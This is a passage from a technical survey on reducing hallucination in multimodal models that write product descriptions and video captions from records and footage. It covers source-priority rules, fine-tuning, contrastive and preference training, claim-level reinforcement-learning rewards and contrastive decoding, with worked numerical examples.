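| CPM | yes | 14.6% | 23.1% | 62.3% | 61% |
| E-MMAD's own model | no | 13.8% | 27.0% | 59.2% | 66% |
| E-MMAD's own model | yes | 18.7% | 20.2% | 61.1% | 52% |

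Placeholders reduced errors and increased correct attributes in all three systems, which is fairly good evidence that they help. The absolute figures are much harder to interpret because about 60% of cases are unknown, and these can include wrong attributes outside the core group. Errors outnumber correct attributes even in the best system.

The metric also checks the text against the wrong reference, the merchant's copy. On average, that copy uses only 6.2 of a listing's 21 or so attribute words, and a system that correctly mentions one of the others gets no credit. If the merchant's copy has a mistake, a system that correctly follows the record may be penalized. The metric can't detect an invented drying time either, because it counts only attributes that the merchant mentioned. Comparing each claim with the record and the video, as in the labelled sweatpants copy earlier, would avoid all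 three problems.

People also judged whether 200 of the generated texts could serve as product descriptions. On average, the dataset's annotators accepted 43% of those from E-MMAD's model and regular online shoppers accepted 53%. For the merchants' own copy, the annotators accepted 77% and the shoppers 87%. The system is from 2022, and its text generator was far weaker than current language models.

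### When a model fills in the record

Many products lack a complete record, so developers have a model predict the attributes from a picture and then generate the text from those predictions. Singh (2025, *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*) trained a small system on 14,200 listings for women's clothing. It predicts 12 attributes, such as neckline and fabric, and puts them in the prompt for a text generator. The reported hallucination rate was 12.7% without the predictions and 7.1% with them.

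This rate is the share of descriptions that contradict the system's own predictions, so it measures consistency, not truth. If the system predicts cotton for a polyester dress and then writes "cotton", the description passes. Wrong predictions like this are likely, since the system's F1 score for predicting attributes was only about 0.34. Singh acknowledges that the measure doesn't guarantee that descriptions match the picture.

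In another of Singh's experiments, the system had no training in predicting attributes, and its hallucination rate was 67%. Singh takes this as evidence that predicting attributes keeps the text accurate. But this version's predictions were almost worthless (an F1 score of 0.017), so even a perfectly accurate description would often have contradicted them.

For a pink and grey georgette sari, the system predicted "Unknown" for the fabric, but the text generator still gave it as pure cotton in the title and mentioned a silk blend in the description. The generator should treat an unknown field as an instruction to leave the fact out, instead of guessing as it did here.

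*Visual Zero-Shot E-Commerce Product Attribute Value Extraction* (2025) describes a model that made a similar mistake, giving "gaming mouse" as the brand of a Corsair mouse because it had seen many gaming mice and few Corsair products. Reading the text in the picture corrected this, but it couldn't recover numbers that the picture didn't show, such as a maximum output. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026) tested a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on industrial products and found that it extracted a smaller share of the attributes as the number of pictures and attributes grew, so long records are likely to have more gaps.

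A second model doesn't reliably catch these errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of language models checked attribute values against product descriptions. The panel marked "no alarm" as correct for a wall clock whose description didn't mention an alarm. The panel's error rate was 14.5% for wall art and about 10% for clocks and binoculars, although each figure comes from fewer than 70 examples.

A record should show where each value came from. Otherwise, a brand that the manufacturer supplied and a fabric that a model guessed from a photograph look equally reliable in the prompt.

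### Wrong and outdated records

Records made by people are often wrong too. Ovcharenko and Schelter (2025), in *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images*, found several errors on Amazon within a few minutes. One listing described a LEGO set as suitable for four-month-old babies, although the box was marked for ages 16 and over. Another listed a pink toilet seat as white. They also interviewed the quality team of a large shopping platform, whose tens of millions of products come mostly from several thousand outside sellers. The team uses language models to check a few attributes, but finds it too expensive to check the rest this way.

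Some values are in the wrong field. *Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families* (2026) mentions scents listed as sizes and pack counts as colours. A placeholder system would insert such a value unchanged, producing "available in lavender" in a sentence meant to give the size.

Records can also be incomplete or out of date. Jin and colleagues found goals missing from the data for 133 of their initial 471 football matches, and added 188 goals from another website. Without this correction, GameSight could have given the wrong score even when it copied its record accurately. Substitutions were also missing, which leaves players in the line-up after they have left the pitch. Prices and stock levels change just as quickly, so each field in a record needs a date, and the software should not use a price that is too old.

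Comparing records with pictures finds some errors. Ovcharenko and Schelter put a false value into half of the test records in four product collections, then tested several detection methods. A tool that read only the tables had F1 scores of 0.34 or less. The best method overall used both tables and pictures. It scored between 0.73 and 0.89 on three collections but found only 47% of the errors in the largest.

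These results would look much worse in a real shop, where far fewer than half of the records are wrong. On the sports products, the best method found 75% of the errors, and 72% of the records it flagged were wrong. This implies it also flagged about 29% of the correct records. At those rates, in 1,000 records with 20 errors, it would find 15 errors and raise about 286 false alarms. Such a tool can still choose records for a person to check, but it shouldn't correct them.

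### Ignored fields and invention around correct values

A correct field doesn't help if the model ignores it, as Llama 4 Scout did when it changed the date in a record about the Battle of White Mountain. The risk is greatest when a value is surprising, because that is when the record differs most from the language prior.

A developer can test whether the model uses the brand in the supplied record by replacing it in 20 records with an invented one, such as "Velmora", and counting how many texts use the new name. If the original brand, such as "Adidas", still appears, the model is taking it from the video or from its language prior. The test works best with videos that don't show the logo.

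Correct values can also lead a model to invent claims. Given "Pure cotton", it can easily add "breathable", "gentle on sensitive skin" and "gets softer with every wash". The record supports none of these, though they seem to follow from the field. Placeholders don't prevent this, because they control only the value, not the words around it. Adding a field for approved benefits that someone has checked for this product, and telling the model in the prompt not to mention any others, can reduce the problem.

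### When the record and the video disagree

Developers sometimes give the model both sources and expect it to choose the right one. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on questions about pictures, adding a text that supported a false answer and warning the models that the text might be wrong. The table shows how often a model followed the text instead of the picture. It counts only cases where the two led the model to different answers and it gave one of them.

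| Model | Photographs | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% |

Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on the picture made little difference. It followed the text in 14.2% of cases, compared with 16.8% when told to focus on the text. In another test, models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the site's code. When the code contained a false brand name, Molmo's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

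Other models err in the opposite direction. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision and InstructBLIP tended to report what was in the picture even when asked what the caption said. This tendency would be just as bad for a shop that wants the model to follow its record.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for these differences. They measured how strongly four open models favoured one answer over another when they had only the text, only the picture, or neither. From these measurements, they predicted the models' preference when they had both:

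s = a × T + b × V + k

T and V are the strengths of the evidence from the text and the picture, respectively. Each is positive if it favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the picture's. The weights a and b show how much the model relies on each source, and k is its bias before it receives either. The model gives the text's answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−s), so it is more likely to give that answer when s is positive.

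Suppose the record has "Pure cotton", a washing label in the video reads "95% cotton", and the model weights both sources equally and has no prior preference. If T is 3 and V is −4, then s is −1, and the model chooses "Pure cotton" 27% of the time. If lowering the video's resolution makes the label harder to read and weakens V to −2, then s is 1 and the probability rises to 73%.

The formula explained at least 80% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3. Much as in the example, slightly blurring documents was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the picture's answer to the text's. The formula's predictions also matched the behaviour of larger models from the same families. Barua and colleagues tested only still pictures, so models may behave differently with video. But the result suggests that a model follows whichever source gives clearer evidence, and a clear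 record can still be wrong. A developer who wants a particular fact to come from a particular source should build that rule into the software instead of relying on the model.

### Which source should decide which fact

The following rule is a starting point for product copy and match reports. Each fact comes from the source most likely to be right about it, and a person reviews serious conflicts between sources.

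| Kind of fact | Source that decides | If the other source disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, model number, country of origin | Record from the manufacturer or seller | Ask the seller if a logo or label is legible |
| Material, size, capacity | Record | Ask the seller if a label is legible |
| Price, stock, delivery | Current shop database | Ignore prices in the video |
| Colours available | Record | Ask the seller if the colour in the video isn't listed |
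| Visible features, such as stripes or pockets | Video | Leave the feature out until someone has checked it |
| What happens in the clip | Video | Ignore the record |
| Age limits and safety warnings | Record, after a person has checked it | Stop publication |
| Benefits, such as "waterproof" | Approved list in the record | Leave out claims from speech or banners |
| Score, scorer, time of a goal | Official match record | Check a second record |
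| How a goal was scored | Video | Use a general word, such as "scored" |

If the deciding source doesn't contain a fact, the text should leave it out unless the team has approved using the other source for that kind of fact. A legible logo might be enough to name a brand, but the look of a fabric isn't enough to call it cotton.

Suppose the sweatpants record has "Adidas", "Pure cotton", "black" and a current price of $40. In the video, a man wears grey sweatpants with three stripes, the washing label reads "95% cotton", and a banner offers them for $30. The software accepts the brand and the $40 price, takes the stripes from the video and holds back the material and colour until the seller replies. It then gives the model a record with only the accepted values:

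Brand: Adidas | Price: $40 | Visible design: three stripes | Material: do not mention | Colour: do not mention

If the model also receives the video, its input still includes the label, the banner and the grey fabric. For copy that doesn't need to describe the footage, it is safer to extract the visible facts first and give the model only the record.

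## Training models to make supported statements

A checked record helps with the facts it contains, but a model can still add unsupported claims, such as "breathable" next to a correct "pure cotton". Training can make such additions less likely, but ordinary training on reference texts isn't well suited to this because it doesn't distinguish false claims from unusual wording.

### Why imitation is not enough

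Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on sources paired with reference texts. It lowers the log loss from the example of the two shoes, added up over the reference text's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

loss = −log p(y₁ | source) − log p(y₂ | source, y₁) − …

Suppose the reference is "soft sweatpants from Adidas", and the model gives "soft" a probability of 0.2 and "Adidas" 0.85. "Soft" adds 1.61 to the loss and "Adidas" adds 0.16, so a stylistic choice counts about ten times as much as the brand. The loss is also the same whether the other 15% goes to "Nike", which is false, or to "the three-stripe brand", which is true.

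Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also gives a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the model always continues from the reference's words. The model may also pick up a stronger model's confident style without its knowledge. After they fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-VL on 78,144 captions written by Gemini 3 Pro, the Qwen model's captions contained answers to 77.5% of the questions in VCapsBench, up from 71.5%, but the share of those answers that were wrong rose from 14.3% to 16.8%.

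Fine-tuning can still help a lot when the model lacks a skill or a vocabulary. In *CineCap*, Mao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught a smaller Qwen3-VL to describe how a clip was filmed, including camera movement and shot size. Fine-tuning alone raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 70.6%.

### Contrasting true captions with invented ones

One remedy is to train the model on false text as well as true text. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents SANTA, a method for video that uses false captions written by the model itself.

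Software first lists the objects and actions in the reference caption, along with their synonyms and broader terms. The model then describes the video while a filter blocks every word on the list and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

new p(word) = p(word) / total probability of the allowed words

Suppose the model gives "turns" a probability of 0.6 after "The man", "jogs" 0.2 and all other words a combined 0.2. With "turns" blocked, the probability of "jogs" rises to 0.5. The caption therefore tends to contain the mistakes the model was most likely to make. It may also mention a real detail that the reference left out, such as a bench in the background, which training would then treat as false.

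SANTA next turns videos and captions into vectors and measures their similarity, s. For a video v with a true caption c and false captions c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(v, c)/τ) / (e^(s(v, c)/τ) + e^(s(v, c₁)/τ) + e^(s(v, c₂)/τ) + …) ]

This loss falls as the video's vector moves closer to the true caption than to the false ones. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The false captions include the invented one and captions of other videos. A second, similar loss matches objects that software has tracked through the frames with the phrases that name them, and a third matches actions with their verbs. The total also includes the ordinary loss, which keeps the model fluent.

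Chang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 42,715 videos. These are the results for captions of the overall content:

| Training | Objects not in reference | Actions not in reference | Reference objects covered | Reference actions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 76.5% | 52.1% | 33.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0% | 67.6% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| SANTA | 69.6% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 32.6% |

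The measure requires exact word matches, so it counts synonyms as hallucinations, and the true error rates must be much lower. Comparing the rows is more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced unmatched actions partly by making the model mention fewer real actions, whereas SANTA reduced unmatched actions with almost no loss of coverage. On DREAM-1K, which compares events instead of single words, SANTA raised the F1 score only from 32.5 to 32.7.

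The invented captions contributed little to these gains. Adding them raised the average F1 score over three types of caption from 37.0 to 37.9 for objects and from 29.9 to 30.0 for actions. Matching tracked objects with phrases raised the scores more, from 34.8 to 36.7 for objects and from 25.5 to 28.9 for actions.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of texts written from the same source and makes the model more likely to generate the better one. Duong and colleagues' SCOPE method builds such pairs for tables and documents without human labels.

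They first fine-tune a model on half of the training examples. For each example in the other half, the reference text serves as the better text, and two models write the worse one together, token by token. Each token comes from the original model with probability α and otherwise from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model receives the record, while the original model receives only the words written so far. For example, the fine-tuned model might write "These Adidas sweatpants are made of", the original model might add "polyester", and the fine-tuned model would then continue. The resulting text is fluent and mostly faithful to the record, with mistakes that come from the language prior.

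The pairs then go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a source c, a better text y⁺ and a worse text y⁻, its loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | c) / p₀(y⁺ | c)] − β log [p(y⁻ | c) / p₀(y⁻ | c)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the better text gains more probability than the worse one, relative to each text's probability under p₀.

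Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log probability of the better text from −40 to −39 and lowers that of the worse text from −42 to −46. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log probability of the better text fell to −45 and that of the worse text to −52, so DPO can reduce its loss while making good text less likely.

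Duong and colleagues ran into this problem when α was low. The two texts in each pair were so alike that training lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. When α was high, the worse texts had so little to do with the record that the model could easily tell them from the better ones and learned almost nothing. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

Llama 2 7B scored 51.9 on an entailment-based measure on ToTTo when trained with SCOPE, compared with 46.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. On the E2E restaurant data, SCOPE raised this model's score from 92.6 to 94.6 but lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's from 93.4 to 91.6. Five people compared descriptions of 125 ToTTo tables. They judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15%, with no difference in the rest. SCOPE treats every reference text as the better one,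 including those that name people missing from the highlighted cells, so it doesn't replace the filtering of training examples described earlier.

For video captions, developers can build preference pairs by having the model write several captions of a clip and a judge choose a better and a worse one. The evidence that this reduces errors is weak. In ARGUS, LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination score of 45% with preference training and 59% without it, but the preference-trained version left out a great deal.

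The developers of video-SALMONN 2, an open model for video with sound, also used preference training. *AVCap* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 21.2% of events and hallucinated 17.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model of similar size, missed 41.7% and hallucinated 15.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Whether preference training makes captions more cautious or more complete probably depends on which captions the developers count as better.

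### Scoring a group of captions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own captions during training and a reward scores them. Several recent captioning systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of captions for the same video, often eight. Each caption's advantage is its reward r compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

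Training makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It maximizes the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Here ρ is the caption's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ close to 1, so that a single update can't change the model too much.

The reward decides what the model learns. Gao and colleagues published Claim-Level Rubric Rewards, or CuRe, in July 2026. Their judge, the largest Qwen3-VL, splits each caption into claims and checks every claim against the video. It then matches the supported claims with those in a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. Let C be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number of supported claims that also match the reference, and R the number of claims in the reference. Then

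precision = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) / C

recall = (M + 0.5 × u) / (R + 0.5 × u)

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall

where u is the number of supported extra claims, S − M, up to a limit of R − M. A claim that matches the reference earns full credit, a true claim that goes beyond it earns half, and a false claim earns nothing. The complete method also groups claims by category and penalizes excessive length, which the following example leaves out.

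Suppose a clip shows a man turning in front of a white wall. The reference contains four claims: the person is a man, he wears sweatpants, they have three stripes, and he turns. The model writes four captions:

- Short: "A man turns."
- Complete: "A man in sweatpants with three stripes turns in front of a white wall."
- Invented: "A man in sweatpants with three stripes turns, closes his pocket zip and jogs away."
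- Padded: "A man turns. The wall is white, the floor is wooden, the light is even, and a plant stands in the corner."

Everything in the padded caption is true.

| Caption | C | S | M | Precision | Recall | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.49 |
| Complete | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | +1.26 |
| Invented | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.30 |
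| Padded | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −1.45 |

The complete caption scores highest, as it should. If the reward were precision alone, the short one would come first. The padded caption scores lowest, although it contains no errors and the invented one contains two. A simpler reward that gave full credit for every true claim would give the padded caption 0.85, putting it ahead of the invented one. Gao and colleagues reduced the credit for extra details because the model could otherwise raise its recall by adding true but redundant ones. That suits a summary of a clip, but the simpler rule might work better for an incident report.

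The judge scores claims separately, but GRPO receives only one number per caption. In this group, training lowers the probability of both "three stripes" and "jogs away" in the invented caption. The model can learn which phrase was wrong only over many groups, as "three stripes" keeps appearing in captions that score well.

### What scoring by claim changed

Gao and colleagues applied CuRe to their fine-tuned model with 8,000 videos. They also trained versions with simpler rewards. On VCapsBench, "wrong" is the share of answers that were incorrect, and "answered" is the share of questions the captions answered.

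| Training | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench wrong | VCapsBench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4% | 38.3% | 14.3% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.4% | 38.8% | 16.8% | 77.5% |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5% | 38.4% | 15.7% | 77.3% |
| Simple claim precision and recall | 42.0% | 36.0% | 16.6% | 78.0% |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1% | 34.6% | 15.1% | 77.8% |
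| CuRe recall only | 36.4% | 39.9% | 16.3% | 78.5% |
| Full CuRe | 48.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 78.6% |

The simple claim reward raised precision on DREAM-1K by more than ten points over fine-tuning but hardly changed the share of wrong answers on VCapsBench. DREAM-1K counts an event as correct only if the reference description contains it, so part of that gain probably comes from learning what reference captions tend to mention. Full CuRe did better on both tests, though its recall on DREAM-1K stayed below that of the fine-tuned model. Because the judge is expensive to run, Gao and colleagues could do only a limited number of repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

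In one cartoon clip, lines drawn around a sack show an impact. The original model mistook them for water spraying out and wrote that SpongeBob was being drenched. The model trained with CuRe described the lines and the sack without guessing at a cause. It also described the event correctly in 45.9% of the EventHallusion clips that show a rare event throughout, up from 32.1%.

### Using the reference as a partial checklist

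*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *ELV-Halluc*) gives the judge the video, the reference and the new caption. The judge looks for facts in the reference that the caption omits and claims in the caption that contradict the reference, then checks each against the video. If the reference calls the trousers black, the caption calls them grey and the video shows grey, the judge does not penalise the caption. The judge scores the caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and writing quality, and the reward is a weighted combination of the three scores. For video, the judge also scores a randomly chosen segment, so that brief details count.

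This judge looks for errors only where the reference and the caption cover the same thing. Lu and colleagues model the consequences with a simple probability. If a video contains N facts, the reference covers m of them at random and the caption makes two errors, the chance that both escape is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1)

With 20 facts and a reference that covers 5, the chance is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%. If the reference covers 10, the chance falls to 24%. Making fewer errors always raises the expected reward, so Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference slows learning but does not change the behavior that training favors.

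Real references consistently include some kinds of facts and omit others, so the weak point is the assumption that they cover facts at random. If no reference mentions how pockets fasten, the model is never penalized for inventing a zip, however long training continues.

Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in two rounds. The first round used references from an existing captioning model. The second started again from the original model and used references written by the model trained in the first round. A factuality score for image captions rose from 76.3 to 81.5 after the first round and 86.4 after the second. Fine-tuning the original model on the best of eight of its own captions, ranked by the same reward, raised the score only to 77.0, so selection alone doesn't explain the gain.

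People then checked five models' captions of 500 images. VCap's captions had the fewest confirmed omissions and the second-fewest confirmed errors. They also averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4. The reward gives writing quality, including conciseness, a weight of only 0.01, so anyone reusing this reward would need a much stronger limit on length.

### Rewarding answers to questions

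MVRCap, described in *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards*, has a reward with three parts:

reward = coverage + factuality + length penalty

To measure coverage, a judge model tries to answer questions about the video from the caption alone. The score is the share it gets right, averaged over six subjects such as actions and camera work. To measure factuality, the same judge checks the caption against a reference text using the lenient comparison described earlier, which also checks for events in the wrong order. The length penalty is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at 1,280. The judge receives only text, so it takes less compute to run than one that processes the video.

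The training data consists of 4,000 captions by Gemini 2.5 Pro for fine-tuning, and 205,000 questions about another 5,000 videos for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 checked both sets against the footage. The developers then removed one part of the reward at a time:

| Training | VDC accuracy | CAPability F1, video subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45.2% | 31.0 |
| Without coverage | 47.1% | 33.8 |
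| Without factuality | 47.9% | 34.1 |
| Without length penalty | 48.7% | 35.8 |
| Full reward | 49.7% | 37.3 |

Every part helped, and reinforcement learning reached only 44.3% on VDC when the model was not fine-tuned first. But VDC, like the coverage reward, scores captions by whether a judge can answer questions from them. Neither column measures false claims separately, so the size of any reduction in hallucination is unknown.

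Like yes/no tests, a reward based only on questions misses any invented detail that no question covers. In the AVCap experiments, Wu and colleagues asked 20 questions per video and rewarded correct answers. Missed events fell from 23.9% to 22.4%, but hallucination barely changed, from 10.4% to 10.3%, which suggests that this weakness matters. When the judge instead gave a single score for the whole caption, hallucination rose to 11.6%. MVRCap's factuality score may correct this weakness, provided that its judge notices the invented details.

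### Short captions and cautious ones

Mao and colleagues first gave equal weight to rewards for precision and recall against the reference, which they call accuracy and completeness. The accuracy reward dominated training, and the model tended to produce short, conservative captions.

For example, suppose the score is the average of precision and recall, and the reference contains ten statements. A caption with four statements, all correct, scores 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. A caption with eight statements, six of them correct, scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675, although it contains two more correct statements.

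Their solution was a coverage reward that compares the number of statements in the caption, C, with the number in the reference, R:

coverage reward = −min(1, |R − C| / R)

It has a weight of 0.1 and applies only when accuracy is above 75%, because demanding more statements from an inaccurate model could encourage guessing. In the example, it lowers the short caption's reward to 0.64 and leaves the longer caption's at 0.675.

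| Reward | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 69.4% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| The same, plus a term for length | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus coverage at all times | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus coverage above 75% accuracy | 72.4% | 74.8% |

Completeness had already risen two points before Mao and colleagues added the coverage reward, so the bias towards caution was mild. The reward raised completeness another point without reducing accuracy. Controlling the number of words worked less well because it produced longer captions with more mistakes.

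The same reward may allow too much guessing for a publisher. Adding a statement to the short caption raises the expected reward only if the statement is at least 67% likely to be correct. For the longer caption, which already contains two mistakes, 39% is enough. The reward therefore encourages less certain guesses as a caption gets worse. Even if the reward measured only accuracy, the threshold for the longer caption would be just 75%, its current accuracy. A team that wants 90% certainty for every claim needs a fixed penalty for each false one, such as the nine points in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues.

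Results on VCapsBench give a rough idea of the balance that CuRe and VCap reached. The table converts them into answers per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 61.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 |
| The same, after fine-tuning and CuRe | 67.8 | 10.8 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 63.3 | 8.5 | 28.3 |
| The same, after VCap | 72.2 | 11.4 | 16.4 |

CuRe's training added about eleven right answers for every extra wrong one, and VCap's added three. A shop willing to give up nine correct details to avoid one false one would therefore accept CuRe's training but not VCap's. The two 30B rows aren't directly comparable with the two 8B rows, because the studies ran the test differently and got different scores for the same untrained model.

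SANTA and SCOPE have no setting for adjusting the balance between precision and completeness. Their models learn that balance from the reference texts, so long, detailed references will push them towards including more. MVRCap weights coverage and factuality equally, but its coverage score rewards only additional information. A team writing product copy would probably want to give factuality more weight.

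### When the judge or the reference is wrong

Reinforcement learning makes the model better at earning the reward, including any part of it that rests on a mistake. In the group of four captions, suppose the judge wrongly accepts "jogs away". In a second case, the reference also says that the man jogs away. The CuRe rewards become:

| Caption | No mistakes | Judge accepts jogging | Judge accepts it and reference contains it |
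|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Complete | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.875 |
| Invented | 0.77 | 0.825 | 0.883 |
| Padded | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

One wrong verdict raises the invented caption's score above the group's average of 0.81, so training makes that caption more probable. When the reference contains the same mistake, the invented caption scores higher than the correct one.

If only the reference is wrong and the judge rejects the claim that the man jogs, the correct caption still ranks first. This is the main advantage of checking claims against the video, as CuRe and VCap do. MVRCap's judge can't correct the reference, so a caption that accurately says the man only turns may lose points for contradicting it. MVRCap depends on its developers removing such mistakes from the references before training.

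Random errors by the judge do limited harm because they favour different claims in different groups and partly cancel out. Consistent errors are worse; for example, a judge that accepts "breathable" for every cotton garment will teach the model to write it every time. The risk is probably higher when the judge and the model come from the same family, as in CuRe, since they may misread the same frames.

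There is little direct evidence on how accurate these judges are. VCap's reward agreed with people about which of two image captions was better in 61.1% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. That figure counts ties as agreement, so it overstates the judge's accuracy. A weak signal can still train a model if it favors better texts on average, but 61% agreement is far too low for approving individual texts.

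Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing part of the judge's input. The factuality score for images ended at 76.3 without the reference caption, no better than before training, and at 81.4 without the image, almost the same as with both. They didn't repeat this test on video, where finding a brief event is even harder.

Evidence from outside the captions can make the reward more reliable. In *EgoCaptioner*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe first-person video. For some clips, they have measurements of how the wearer's body and head moved. Software turns these measurements into facts with start and end times, which are added to the reference facts used in the reward. When the reward didn't include facts at all, the model scored worse on all three reported measures than it did after fine-tuning alone. They don't test the sensor facts separately, so it is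 unclear how much those facts contribute.

A shop's records provide similar evidence. A program can compare the brand, material and price in each generated text with the checked fields and subtract a fixed penalty for each mismatch, so the judge model only has to assess claims about the footage. Before training, the team should test the judge on captions that people have labelled. It should repeat the test on captions from the trained model, because those are most likely to contain mistakes that the judge accepts.

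## Correcting errors without retraining the model

A team that uses another company's model often can't train it, and even a well-trained model makes mistakes. Without retraining, the team can use a different decoding procedure to change which words the model picks as it writes. It can also use a checker to compare the finished draft with the source and delete or correct false claims.

### Favouring words that depend on the video

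If a model writes "jogs" only because it has detected a running track, it will probably still write "jogs" when the man is too blurred to make out. Contrastive decoding makes use of this. At each step, the software runs the model on the real video and on a degraded copy, then favours words that are less probable with the degraded copy. If p is a word's probability given the real video and p⁻ its probability given the copy, then

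score(word) = p^(1 + α) / (p⁻)^α

and the software rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Most papers write the same rule as (1 + α)z − αz⁻, where z and z⁻ are logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

Suppose the video shows a man turning on a running track, the text so far is "The man", and α is 1. The probabilities are invented:

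| Word | Real video | Degraded video | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jogs | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50² / 0.70 = 0.36 | 28% |
| turns | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40² / 0.20 = 0.80 | 64% |
| stands | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.10 | 8% |

"Turns" overtakes "jogs" because its probability depends more on the footage.

The division can also favour nonsensical words. If "yodels" had a probability of 0.001 with the real video and 0.000001 with the copy, its score would be 1.00, the highest. Most methods therefore add a plausibility rule, which first discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off here is 0.05, so "yodels" is discarded.

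Contrastive decoding can't recover an event that the sampled frames missed. It may also make some errors worse. In the shop video discussed earlier, the model described the sweatpants as having a zip that belonged to a jacket in another scene. Degrading the whole video would hide the jacket too, so contrastive decoding would treat "zip" as a word that depends on the footage and raise its probability.

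Methods differ mainly in how they degrade the input. Some add noise to the picture. Kong and colleagues try to remove only the motion, so that the model can't distinguish a book opening from a book closing. Their method, MotionCD, computes z⁻ by averaging the logits for the clip and for the same clip played backwards. They report an improvement of up to 15.1% on their own test of motion errors.

### Two methods from 2026

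Xing, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, work on questions that involve several things at once, such as an object's colour, its movement and the movement of the camera. Their method, TriCD, adds a third version of the video, in which software strengthens the tokens for prominent and moving objects:

new logit = z + 0.8 × (z⁺ − z) + 0.4 × (z − z⁻)

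Here z⁺ comes from the strengthened version and z⁻ from the degraded one. For each video, a small network selects from eight ways to degrade it, including reversing, blurring and removing the colour. The video model stays fixed, but this network and the one that controls the strengthening need training.

Their benchmark, OmniVCHall, has 823 videos and 9,027 questions. These are the accuracy figures on the part kept for testing:

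| Questions | Qwen3-VL 8B | With TriCD | VideoLLaMA3 7B | With TriCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, one factor | 75% | 79% | 67% | 74% |
| Yes/no, several factors | 69% | 78% | 61% | 69% |
| Multiple choice, one factor | 61% | 66% | 56% | 63% |
| Multiple choice, several factors | 53% | 64% | 48% | 55% |
| All | 67% | 73% | 60% | 67% |

People answer about 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Qwen3-VL's average time per question rose from 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. Choosing the degradations at random lowered accuracy to 63%, below the unmodified model's, so the gain depends on the trained choice. But the network learned this choice from other questions in the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on a shop's videos.

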